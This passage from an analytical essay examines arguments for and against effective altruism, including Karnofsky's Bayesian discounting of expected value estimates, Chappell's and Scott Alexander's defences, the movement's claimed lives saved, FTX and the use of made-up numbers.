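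There is a more exact way to discount a shaky figure. GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally* (2011), by Karnofsky, starts with restaurants. Most people would trust one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 stars over one with three reviews averaging 5, because three reviews are too few to move them far from what they expect of restaurants in general. The same goes for charities. A donor should combine the new estimate with her prior, meaning what she expected before she saw it, and give more weight to whichever is more precise. If both her prior and the estimate's errors follow a bell curve:

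adjusted estimate = (m/s² + x/e²) / (1/s² + 1/e²)

Here m is the average she expected and s² is the variance of her prior, which is larger if she thinks charities differ widely. The new estimate is x, and e² is the variance of its likely error. Suppose she expects a charity to do 1 unit of good per dollar, with a variance of 1, and then reads an estimate of 100.

- Error variance of 1: (1 + 100) / (1 + 1) = 50.5
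- Error variance of 99: (1 + 100/99) / (1 + 1/99) = 1.99

Most of the drop in the second result comes from her prior, which made a value anywhere near 100 almost impossible. The estimate itself is typically off by only about 10, since its error variance is 99. If she had thought charities differed more, with a variance of 100 instead of 1, the adjusted figure would be about 51. People who agree about the evidence can therefore disagree widely about the answer because their priors differ.

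Karnofsky uses the same method on extravagant claims. Suppose a donor's prior has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and someone tells her that an action is worth X, with a typical error as large as X. The formula values the action at X/(X² + 1), which shrinks as X grows beyond 1. She might think it cautious to assume instead a 99.99 percent chance that the claim is worthless, but that would value the action at X/10,000, which is still huge if X is huge. For a claim of 1 million, the formula gives about one-millionth and the 99.99 percent discount gives 100.

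### Does a 1 percent credence only remove two zeros?

Chappell endorsed Karnofsky's analysis at the time. In *Error-Adjusted Expected Value* (2011), he said he had always been suspicious of treating a rough guess about the chance that some futuristic technology will destroy the world like a well-established probability of an asteroid strike. Yet in the shrimp essay, he argues that doubts about longtermism don't undermine its astronomical stakes, because even a 1 percent credence in the necessary assumptions only removes two zeros from them. In 2025 he states a general rule that one credible model with extremely high stakes is enough, unless other possibilities cancel it out.

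The arithmetic is correct, since one percent of 10 million billion future lives is still 100,000 billion. The reasoning is also compatible with Karnofsky's formula if the donor reaches the 1 percent after taking her prior into account. But if her prior is a narrow bell curve like the one above, a rough estimate could never raise the probability to 1 percent, because such extreme values start far below that. In a comment on Karnofsky's post, Toby Ord denied that a bell curve, or its logarithmic version, is the right shape for such cases. If he is right, very large values may be less improbable than Karnofsky's example implies.

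Chappell makes an exception for Pascal's mugger, a stranger who threatens some unimaginable harm unless his victim hands over a few dollars. In *All of Richard Y Chappell's Comments + Replies*, he says he would treat such a threat as less probable in proportion to its size. He doesn't do the same for extinction scenarios because he finds them much more credible. His answer therefore depends on a judgment of credibility that doesn't follow from the rule about zeros.

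The philosopher David Thorstad makes this point in Reflective Altruism's *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025). The largest estimates of the value of preventing extinction depend on the risk being very high this century, falling dramatically within a few centuries, and then staying low for perhaps a million years or more. Thorstad sees no reason to give this combination a 1 percent probability without substantial argument. There are countless stories about the far future, and at most a hundred mutually incompatible ones can each have a 1 percent chance.

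He adds that longtermists can't keep giving the same reply. If a project's value depends on eight assumptions, each with a 1 percent chance of being true given the ones before it, a payoff of 10 million billion lives has an expected value of one life.

Chappell responds that Thorstad's scepticism also rests on strong assumptions, such as apparent confidence that nobody will colonise other star systems within two thousand years. It seems right that neither side can simply treat its own prior as the default, but a donor who doesn't already find the longtermist story credible still has little reason to start at 1 percent.

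She also needs some reason to think her money would change the outcome. In an exchange in Chappell's collected replies, Vasco Grilo imagines a project that postpones the extinction of 10 billion people by one second. The project adds only 317 years of human life, however valuable the future might have been.

### Do the critics cost lives?

In *Marginal Persuasion* (2025), Chappell asks critics whether people in general should be slightly more or slightly less impartial and attentive to cost-effectiveness than they are now. He thinks the answer is obviously "more", even for someone who rejects shrimp welfare and longtermism. By his account, he once asked Crary whether she saw any moral risk in discouraging effective altruism while children die of malaria, and she wouldn't seriously engage with the question.

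Chappell argues that if a critic persuades one person not to earn to give, and that person would have donated an extra $50,000 a year to GiveWell's top charities, then about ten more people die each year, at $5,000 per life saved. He concludes that political opponents of effective altruism have very likely caused the deaths of a great many children. He exempts people who criticise the movement's current priorities in order to improve them, and notes that effective altruist organisations once awarded $120,000 in prizes for criticism.

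The division is correct, but he gives data only for the cost of saving a life. He would also need evidence that the criticism reduces giving. Researchers could test this by showing an article like Wenar's to a random half of a large group of donors and comparing what the two halves gave over the following year. The number of deaths also depends on where the money went instead. If the lost donor gave the same $50,000 to a charity half as effective, the difference would be five deaths.

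Hostile criticism may also save lives if it exposes a mistake. If it led GiveWell to move $10 million from a programme that saves a life for $6,000 to one that saves a life for $5,000, the change would save about 333 more people, enough to offset losing Chappell's donor for 33 years.

Even a proven death toll wouldn't show that the critics are wrong, and Chappell agrees that academics should judge claims mainly on their merits. He also says that by "caused" he means only that the deaths would not otherwise have happened. In that sense, a lawyer who gives $50,000 a year when she could give $100,000 also causes ten deaths a year, and Chappell thinks it unreasonable to criticise everyone who gives less than the ideal amount.

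## Scott Alexander on the basic duty to give and the movement's record

In *Effective Altruism As A Tower Of Assumptions*, a 2022 essay in his newsletter Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander repeatedly asks imaginary critics of effective altruism whether they give 10 percent of their income to charity. When one complains that effective altruists fund weird science-fiction charities, Alexander asks whether the critic gives 10 percent to ordinary ones. When another says that charity distracts from systemic change, he asks whether she is working hard for systemic change. When one critic gives in and says he now donates 10 percent, Alexander tells him to donate more effectively.

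### A tower with a simple base

Alexander pictures the beliefs of effective altruists as a tower. Someone who refutes a belief near the top leaves the lower floors standing, so a person who thinks AI risk is stupid doesn't yet have a reason to oppose effective altruism. He begins with about the wildest idea available, which the writer Freddie deBoer had found online: people should wipe out predators to spare their prey. A reader who rejects that can go down a floor at a time:

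- Give 10 percent to ordinary animal causes, such as ending factory farming.
- If animal welfare also seems wacky, give 10 percent to poor people in developing countries.
- If 10 percent is the wrong number, or help should stay closer to home, give some time or money to poor people at home, in a planned way.

Alexander argues that anyone who won't do even the last of these has a deeper objection than those about AI or animals, and should discuss that instead. He compares such critics to an atheist who rejects Christianity because one translation of the Bible has errors.

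This is a good answer to people who dismiss the whole project because of its strangest conclusions. But the 10 percent question can't show whether a criticism is true, since someone who gives nothing may still be right that a charity wastes money. Like McMahan's charge of bad faith, the question is about the critic, and Alexander half admits this. When an imaginary critic accuses him of using the idea of altruism to shield a flawed community, he answers "You caught me" and asks the question again.

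The argument also doesn't defend how the movement spends its money. DeBoer complains that MacAskill spent $10 million promoting a book, and a donor could agree with him and still buy malaria nets. Techdirt's *Effective Altruism's Bait-and-Switch* makes the related charge that the movement attracts people with global poverty and then moves them on to AI. Even if that is true, money given to the Against Malaria Foundation still buys nets. People who give the movement their time, or give money to a fund whose managers decide how to spend it, have less control over which causes they support.

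Crary's objection is harder to limit, because it applies near the base. Alexander's summary of the core has two parts: commit some share of your money or time, then "make those resources go as far as possible". Crary denies that people can always rank the results of different actions, so she could accept the first part and reject much of the second. That would leave regular, planned giving, which churches have organised for centuries. A commenter on Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, pointed out that tithes are old and that only the focus on effectiveness is new. Nearly everyone accepts regular giving, but critics like Crary dispute the focus on effectiveness, which is the distinctive part of the base.

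### A drowning child every hour

Alexander says little in the tower essay about how much people owe. He returns to the duty to give in *More Drowning Children* (Astral Codex Ten, 2025), where he discusses the "Copenhagen interpretation of ethics", the view that people become responsible for a problem by getting involved with it and can escape the duty by keeping away. He thinks this explains only half the puzzle. To show the rest, he imagines that you inherit a cabin downstream of a vast, half-magical city. Every child who falls into the city's water floats past your cabin, about one an hour.

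Suppose each rescue takes ten minutes. Saving one child requires very little sacrifice, but saving all 24 takes four hours a day. If you gave a tenth of your 16 waking hours, you would save nine children and let 15 drown. Almost everyone would condemn Singer's walker for leaving one child in the pond, but it is much less clear what to think of someone who saves nine a day and then stops.

Readers disagreed about the case in the comments on Astral Codex Ten. One said that nobody doubts it is good to save another child, and that the dispute is over whether refusing is wrong. Others found the magical city so contrived that they no longer had any intuitions about it. But another reader had donated to malaria nets the day they first read Singer's essay, and had given 10 percent to global health charities ever since.

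Death Is Bad's *Does The Omelas Kid Have An Obligation To Suffer?* objects that effective altruists don't get their limit on giving from their moral theory. That seems true of the 10 percent figure, which Alexander himself calls traditional. He defends it on practical grounds, arguing that people who tried to give everything would go crazy, and that people who give when they feel like it forget to. These are good reasons to choose a fixed share, but they don't show that 9 percent would be too little or 10 percent enough.

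In 2019, Benjamin Hoffman argued that real cases like the drowning child are rare. He thought that too few people die from cheaply preventable causes to justify asking the rich world for a large part of its income, and that donors already had enough money for the problems they could fix. In *There's Lots More To Do*, jefftk (2019) disagreed. GiveWell's grant for nets in the Congo, made seven years later, suggests that there were still cheap ways to save lives.

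### Are the good ideas too obvious to need a movement?

In 2023 deBoer argued in *The Effective Altruism Shell Game 2.0* that everyone who sincerely tries to do good already wants to do it well, so the movement's sensible ideas are not unique to it. He finds its distinctive ideas, such as its fixation on AI catastrophe, absurd. He would keep the malaria prevention and clean water and drop the philosophy.

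In his Astral Codex Ten post *Contra DeBoer On Movement Shell Games*, Alexander replies that agreeing with an aim is very different from acting on it. He defines an effective altruist as someone who commits a considered share of income to charity or takes a charitable job, thinks hard about which charities matter most, preferably with some arithmetic, and follows through on both. He guesses that less than a tenth of people do the first and less than a tenth of those do the second, which would mean that fewer than one person in a hundred does both.

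Alexander compares the movement to Alcoholics Anonymous, since many alcoholics want to quit but only some join. He admits that he probably wouldn't give much if he hadn't taken the Giving What We Can pledge. Most years he means to research charities himself, remembers on 27 December that he hasn't, and gives to whichever one GiveWell ranks first, or sometimes to a movement fund.

This explains very well why a pledge and a charity evaluator are useful, but deBoer could accept both without the rest of the movement. Alexander answers that the organisations share staff, conferences and sometimes money, which explains why they have a common name but doesn't oblige a donor to support them all. His better argument is that anyone who tries serious analysis will feel some temptation to conclude that preventing human extinction matters most. If so, deBoer would need a reason to keep the method but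 reject its strange results, such as a rule against funding anything without evidence from trials. Alexander concedes that people can avoid the conclusion with different assumptions or methods.

### Where the 200,000 lives come from

In November 2023, a year after FTX collapsed, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and then backed down. Some of the board members had links to effective altruism. Alexander complained that the public now knew the movement only for these two episodes, and in Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Effective Altruism* he answered with a list of its achievements. At the top is saving about 200,000 lives. His footnotes combine two figures:

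- The Against Malaria Foundation reports that it has prevented 185,000 deaths.
- Effective altruists gave Malaria Consortium, another charity, about $100 million a year for several years. At $5,000 per life, that saves 20,000 people a year.

Three years of the second would bring the total to 245,000, so Alexander rounds down. He is less careful about dividing credit among donors. GiveWell provides about $90 million of the foundation's roughly $100 million in annual revenue, and he treats the foundation as mainly the movement's own project. Subtracting a tenth for other donors would leave 166,500 deaths prevented.

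He also needs to know what would have happened without the money. In the Congo, GiveWell expects that other funders would have bought half the nets anyway. If the same were true of all the foundation's nets, and its figure doesn't already allow for this, the 185,000 would fall to 92,500. Adding three years of Malaria Consortium's work would bring the total to about 150,000. Other funders may have done some good with the money they saved.

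As a check on his total, Alexander notes that annual malaria deaths fell from about 1 million in 2000 to 600,000 in 2015. But by his own account the movement saved most of its lives recently, so the decline shows only that his total isn't implausibly large. Freiman's 2025 figure for lives saved by GiveWell's donors is also 200,000. If GiveWell's estimates are right, that figure should soon be too low, since GiveWell expects the Congo grant alone to prevent another 67,000 deaths.

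Alexander estimates that the movement saves about 50,000 lives a year, dividing the money GiveWell directed in the previous year by its cost per life saved. He says this is in effect like ending American gun violence, curing melanoma and AIDS, and preventing an attack on the scale of 9/11, which by his figures would together save 20,000 + 8,000 + 13,000 + 3,000 = 44,000 lives a year. Malaria mostly kills young children, so a comparison in years of life would favour the movement even more. The estimate is only as reliable as the cost per life, but if the true cost were twice as high, the movement would still save 25,000 people a year, which would be an extraordinary achievement.

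Alexander spends much less of the essay on harms. He wrote that he wasn't sure the movement's failures cancelled out saving even one life. He withdrew that sentence within days and recorded it on Astral Codex Ten's *Mistakes* page. A friend had convinced him that the sentence was an unfair exaggeration, because destroying $5 billion to $10 billion is very bad however one weighs money against lives, and because fraud also damages social trust.

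At the $9.5 million that the US government typically puts on a life, the financial loss is as bad as about 530 to 1,050 deaths, but at GiveWell's $5,000 per life, the same money could have saved 1 to 2 million people. The government's rate seems fairer, since FTX's customers would not otherwise have given their savings to malaria charities. At that rate, Alexander's broader comparison still holds unless the damage to trust was a couple of hundred times worse than the financial loss.

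Alexander's list also omits smaller harms. It includes a few hundred donated kidneys, a number he calls a wild guess, but doesn't mention the allegations of sexual harassment in the movement. Forum commenters thought an honest account would include both or neither.

### FTX and guilt by association

*In defence of effective altruism*, by the economist John Quiggin, writing as John Q (2023), discusses whether FTX discredits the ideas of effective altruism. Quiggin defends the idea rather than the movement, and describes it as giving poor people what they most need, which is usually money. He thinks the worst kind of personal attack is to reject a claim because a bad person asserted it. For example, the claim that malaria nets save lives would not be false just because Sam Bankman-Fried, FTX's founder, believed it.

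Quiggin adds in a footnote that a person's character does matter when they present evidence, because they may have left out facts that don't suit them. Readers can therefore judge Singer's argument without trusting Singer, but they have good reason to check a supporter's list of the movement's achievements.

Commenters replied that effective altruism itself is a "motte-and-bailey", meaning that its supporters advance a bold claim and retreat to a modest one when challenged. Some supporters may do this, but Quiggin says he is defending only the modest claim.

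Wenar's *Wired* article, *The Deaths of Effective Altruism*, goes beyond guilt by association. It argues that someone who earns to give should maximise wealth, and that someone who tries to profit at every moment will never pay for dull things like auditors. But going without auditors would be foolish even for someone who cared only about donations, because a fraud can end them. DeBoer mentions a more serious problem, taken from the writer Sam Atis, that someone who always tries to increase expected value will accept risks that eventually destroy everything.

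Suppose a trader repeatedly stakes all his money on a bet with a 51 percent chance of doubling it and a 49 percent chance of losing it. Each bet raises his expected wealth by 2 percent, but after ten bets he has about a 0.1 percent chance of having any money left. MacAskill and Pummer's ban on violating constraints rules out stealing from customers, but it doesn't obviously rule out honest gambling. Effective altruists need some other reason to refuse such bets.

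### If the verdict turns on AI

Many leading effective altruists wouldn't use Alexander's accounting. Pablo (2023) shared the essay on the movement's forum, where a commenter pointed out that 200,000 people are about 0.0025 percent of everyone alive. If the movement has raised the risk of human extinction by more than that, it has caused more deaths in expectation than it has prevented, even if future generations count for nothing. The commenter thought the attempt to remove Altman might have changed the risk by more than this, but couldn't tell in which direction. In a 2019 survey that the commenter cites, the movement's leaders wanted 54 percent of its resources to go to long-term causes and 24 percent to short-term ones.

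Ben West replied that Alexander was addressing outsiders and could reasonably argue from their premises. That is fair for outsiders like deBoer, who values malaria prevention and thinks AI risk is nonsense. But Alexander also says he is proud of the work on AI and believes the danger is serious, so by his own standards he has to show that this work did more good than harm.

Alexander's list of effective altruists' achievements includes helping to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. He calls it a technique for controlling AI and says that many consider it the key breakthrough behind ChatGPT. But making AI easier to control can also make it easier to sell, which can speed up the development that safety researchers fear. Effective altruists also helped found Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, and people who worry about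 AI disagree about whether that made things safer.

Some of the entries look weaker now. Alexander says the movement helped persuade OpenAI to dedicate 20 percent of its resources to a team working on aligning future superintelligence, but OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024. He also says that effective altruists have majority control of Anthropic, through its trustees, though this is an achievement only if they use that control well. Fortune (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...*, reports that control is more divided. According to the company's filing to go public, the trust elects a majority of the board, but a single share held through the co-founders' company carries 50.1 percent of the vote on almost everything else.

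In his reply to deBoer the next day, Alexander saw a problem with judging movements by their past. Anti-racists ended slavery and segregation, yet he mostly criticises their successors for comparatively small failures. To avoid a double standard, he suggests asking what a little more support for a movement would do now. He thinks an extra malaria net does almost as much good as it did in 2013, which is all that a donor who buys nets needs to know. But someone who supports the movement as a whole also supports its work on AI.

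### The case for made-up numbers

Alexander defended the use of rough numbers in *If It's Worth Doing, It's Worth Doing With Made-Up Statistics* (2013), on his earlier blog Slate Star Codex. He describes a student who refused to guess the chance that his computer would break down in a given month, because he would be making the number up. Alexander thinks a guess of 5 percent is more informative than no answer, even if the true chance is 20 percent.

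Most critics of quantification don't want to go without an answer, though. They want to use judgment. Alexander replies that judgment is often worse than arithmetic with bad inputs, and his best example is a well-known problem about mammograms. In its usual version, 1 percent of the women have breast cancer, the test detects 80 percent of cancers, and it wrongly flags 9.6 percent of healthy women. The chance that a woman with a positive result has cancer is:

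(0.01 × 0.80) / (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.096) = 7.8 percent

Most doctors guess about 80 percent. Suppose a doctor has forgotten how common the disease is and makes up a figure:

- If she guesses 3 percent, the formula gives 20 percent.
- If she guesses 10 percent, the formula gives 48 percent.

Even when her guess is ten times too high, she gets closer to the truth than her colleagues do by intuition. Alexander also cites an experiment in which people offered about the same amount to save 2,000 birds as to save 200,000.

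Commenters replied that anyone who invents numbers should vary them to see whether the answer changes. They also worried that "5 percent" sounds like research when it is only a guess. Alexander largely agreed and said people should label invented numbers clearly.

A harder problem is that the mammogram question has a right answer, so researchers can find out which method gets closer to it. Alexander began the essay by estimating that life in North Korea is 37 percent as good as life in a rich country, but he doesn't believe this figure is objectively correct. He can reasonably say that 37 is more sensible than 90, but no later observation would show whether it was better than 25, and a charity comparison could depend on the difference. The doctors' mistakes therefore give much stronger support to Chappell's case for estimating deaths and illnesses than to exact weights for different kinds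 of good.

Alexander also warns that arithmetic can lead people to give everything they own to a crazy cult, and that gut feeling is good at preventing this. In Slate Star Codex's *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015), he criticises the journalist Dylan Matthews for making up numbers about extinction risk without checking whether they were remotely believable. He wants people to use numbers and intuitions to correct each other. This works for a problem like a broken computer, but few people have useful intuitions about whether a donation cuts the risk of extinction by one in a billion or one in a trillion.

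In *Why I Am Not A Technocrat* (2019), the Microsoft economist Glen Weyl attacks the view that experts trained in formal methods should make most policy. He thinks effective altruists dismiss knowledge that isn't expressed in the terms they prefer. Alexander answers in *Contra Weyl On Technocracy* (2021), on Astral Codex Ten, that effective altruists use quantification "as a guide to other forms of reasoning" and never skip the issues they can't quantify.

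Elsewhere in the essay he makes a stronger argument, that formal rules limit bias because everyone can inspect them, as with exams for college admission. He describes research on diagnosing psychosis in which a simple algorithm beat doctors, and usually beat even doctors who used it to supplement their own judgment. If charity evaluation were like that, GiveWell should stop using judgment to adjust its results. But charity evaluation is probably different, because the researchers could test the algorithm against actual diagnoses, while GiveWell can't look up how many children would have died without its nets. Alexander's more modest claim, that numbers should guide judgment, is the one that fits effective altruism.

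Alexander does point to one striking success, the movement's early concern about pandemics. A few months before Covid, Weyl had listed biological catastrophe among the extremely unlikely risks that effective altruists worried about. By then Open Philanthropy, a large funder in the movement, had spent almost $50 million on preparing for pandemics. One good judgment is encouraging, but it doesn't establish a track record, and Alexander doesn't estimate how many lives the money saved.

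Alexander also makes a point that supports Weyl. He says city planners can easily list a design's short commutes and fast traffic, while residents may be able to say only that "it doesn't feel right". Donors who compare charities by their numbers can overlook similar objections, and a more careful estimate won't correct this unless somebody also asks the people the charity is meant to help.
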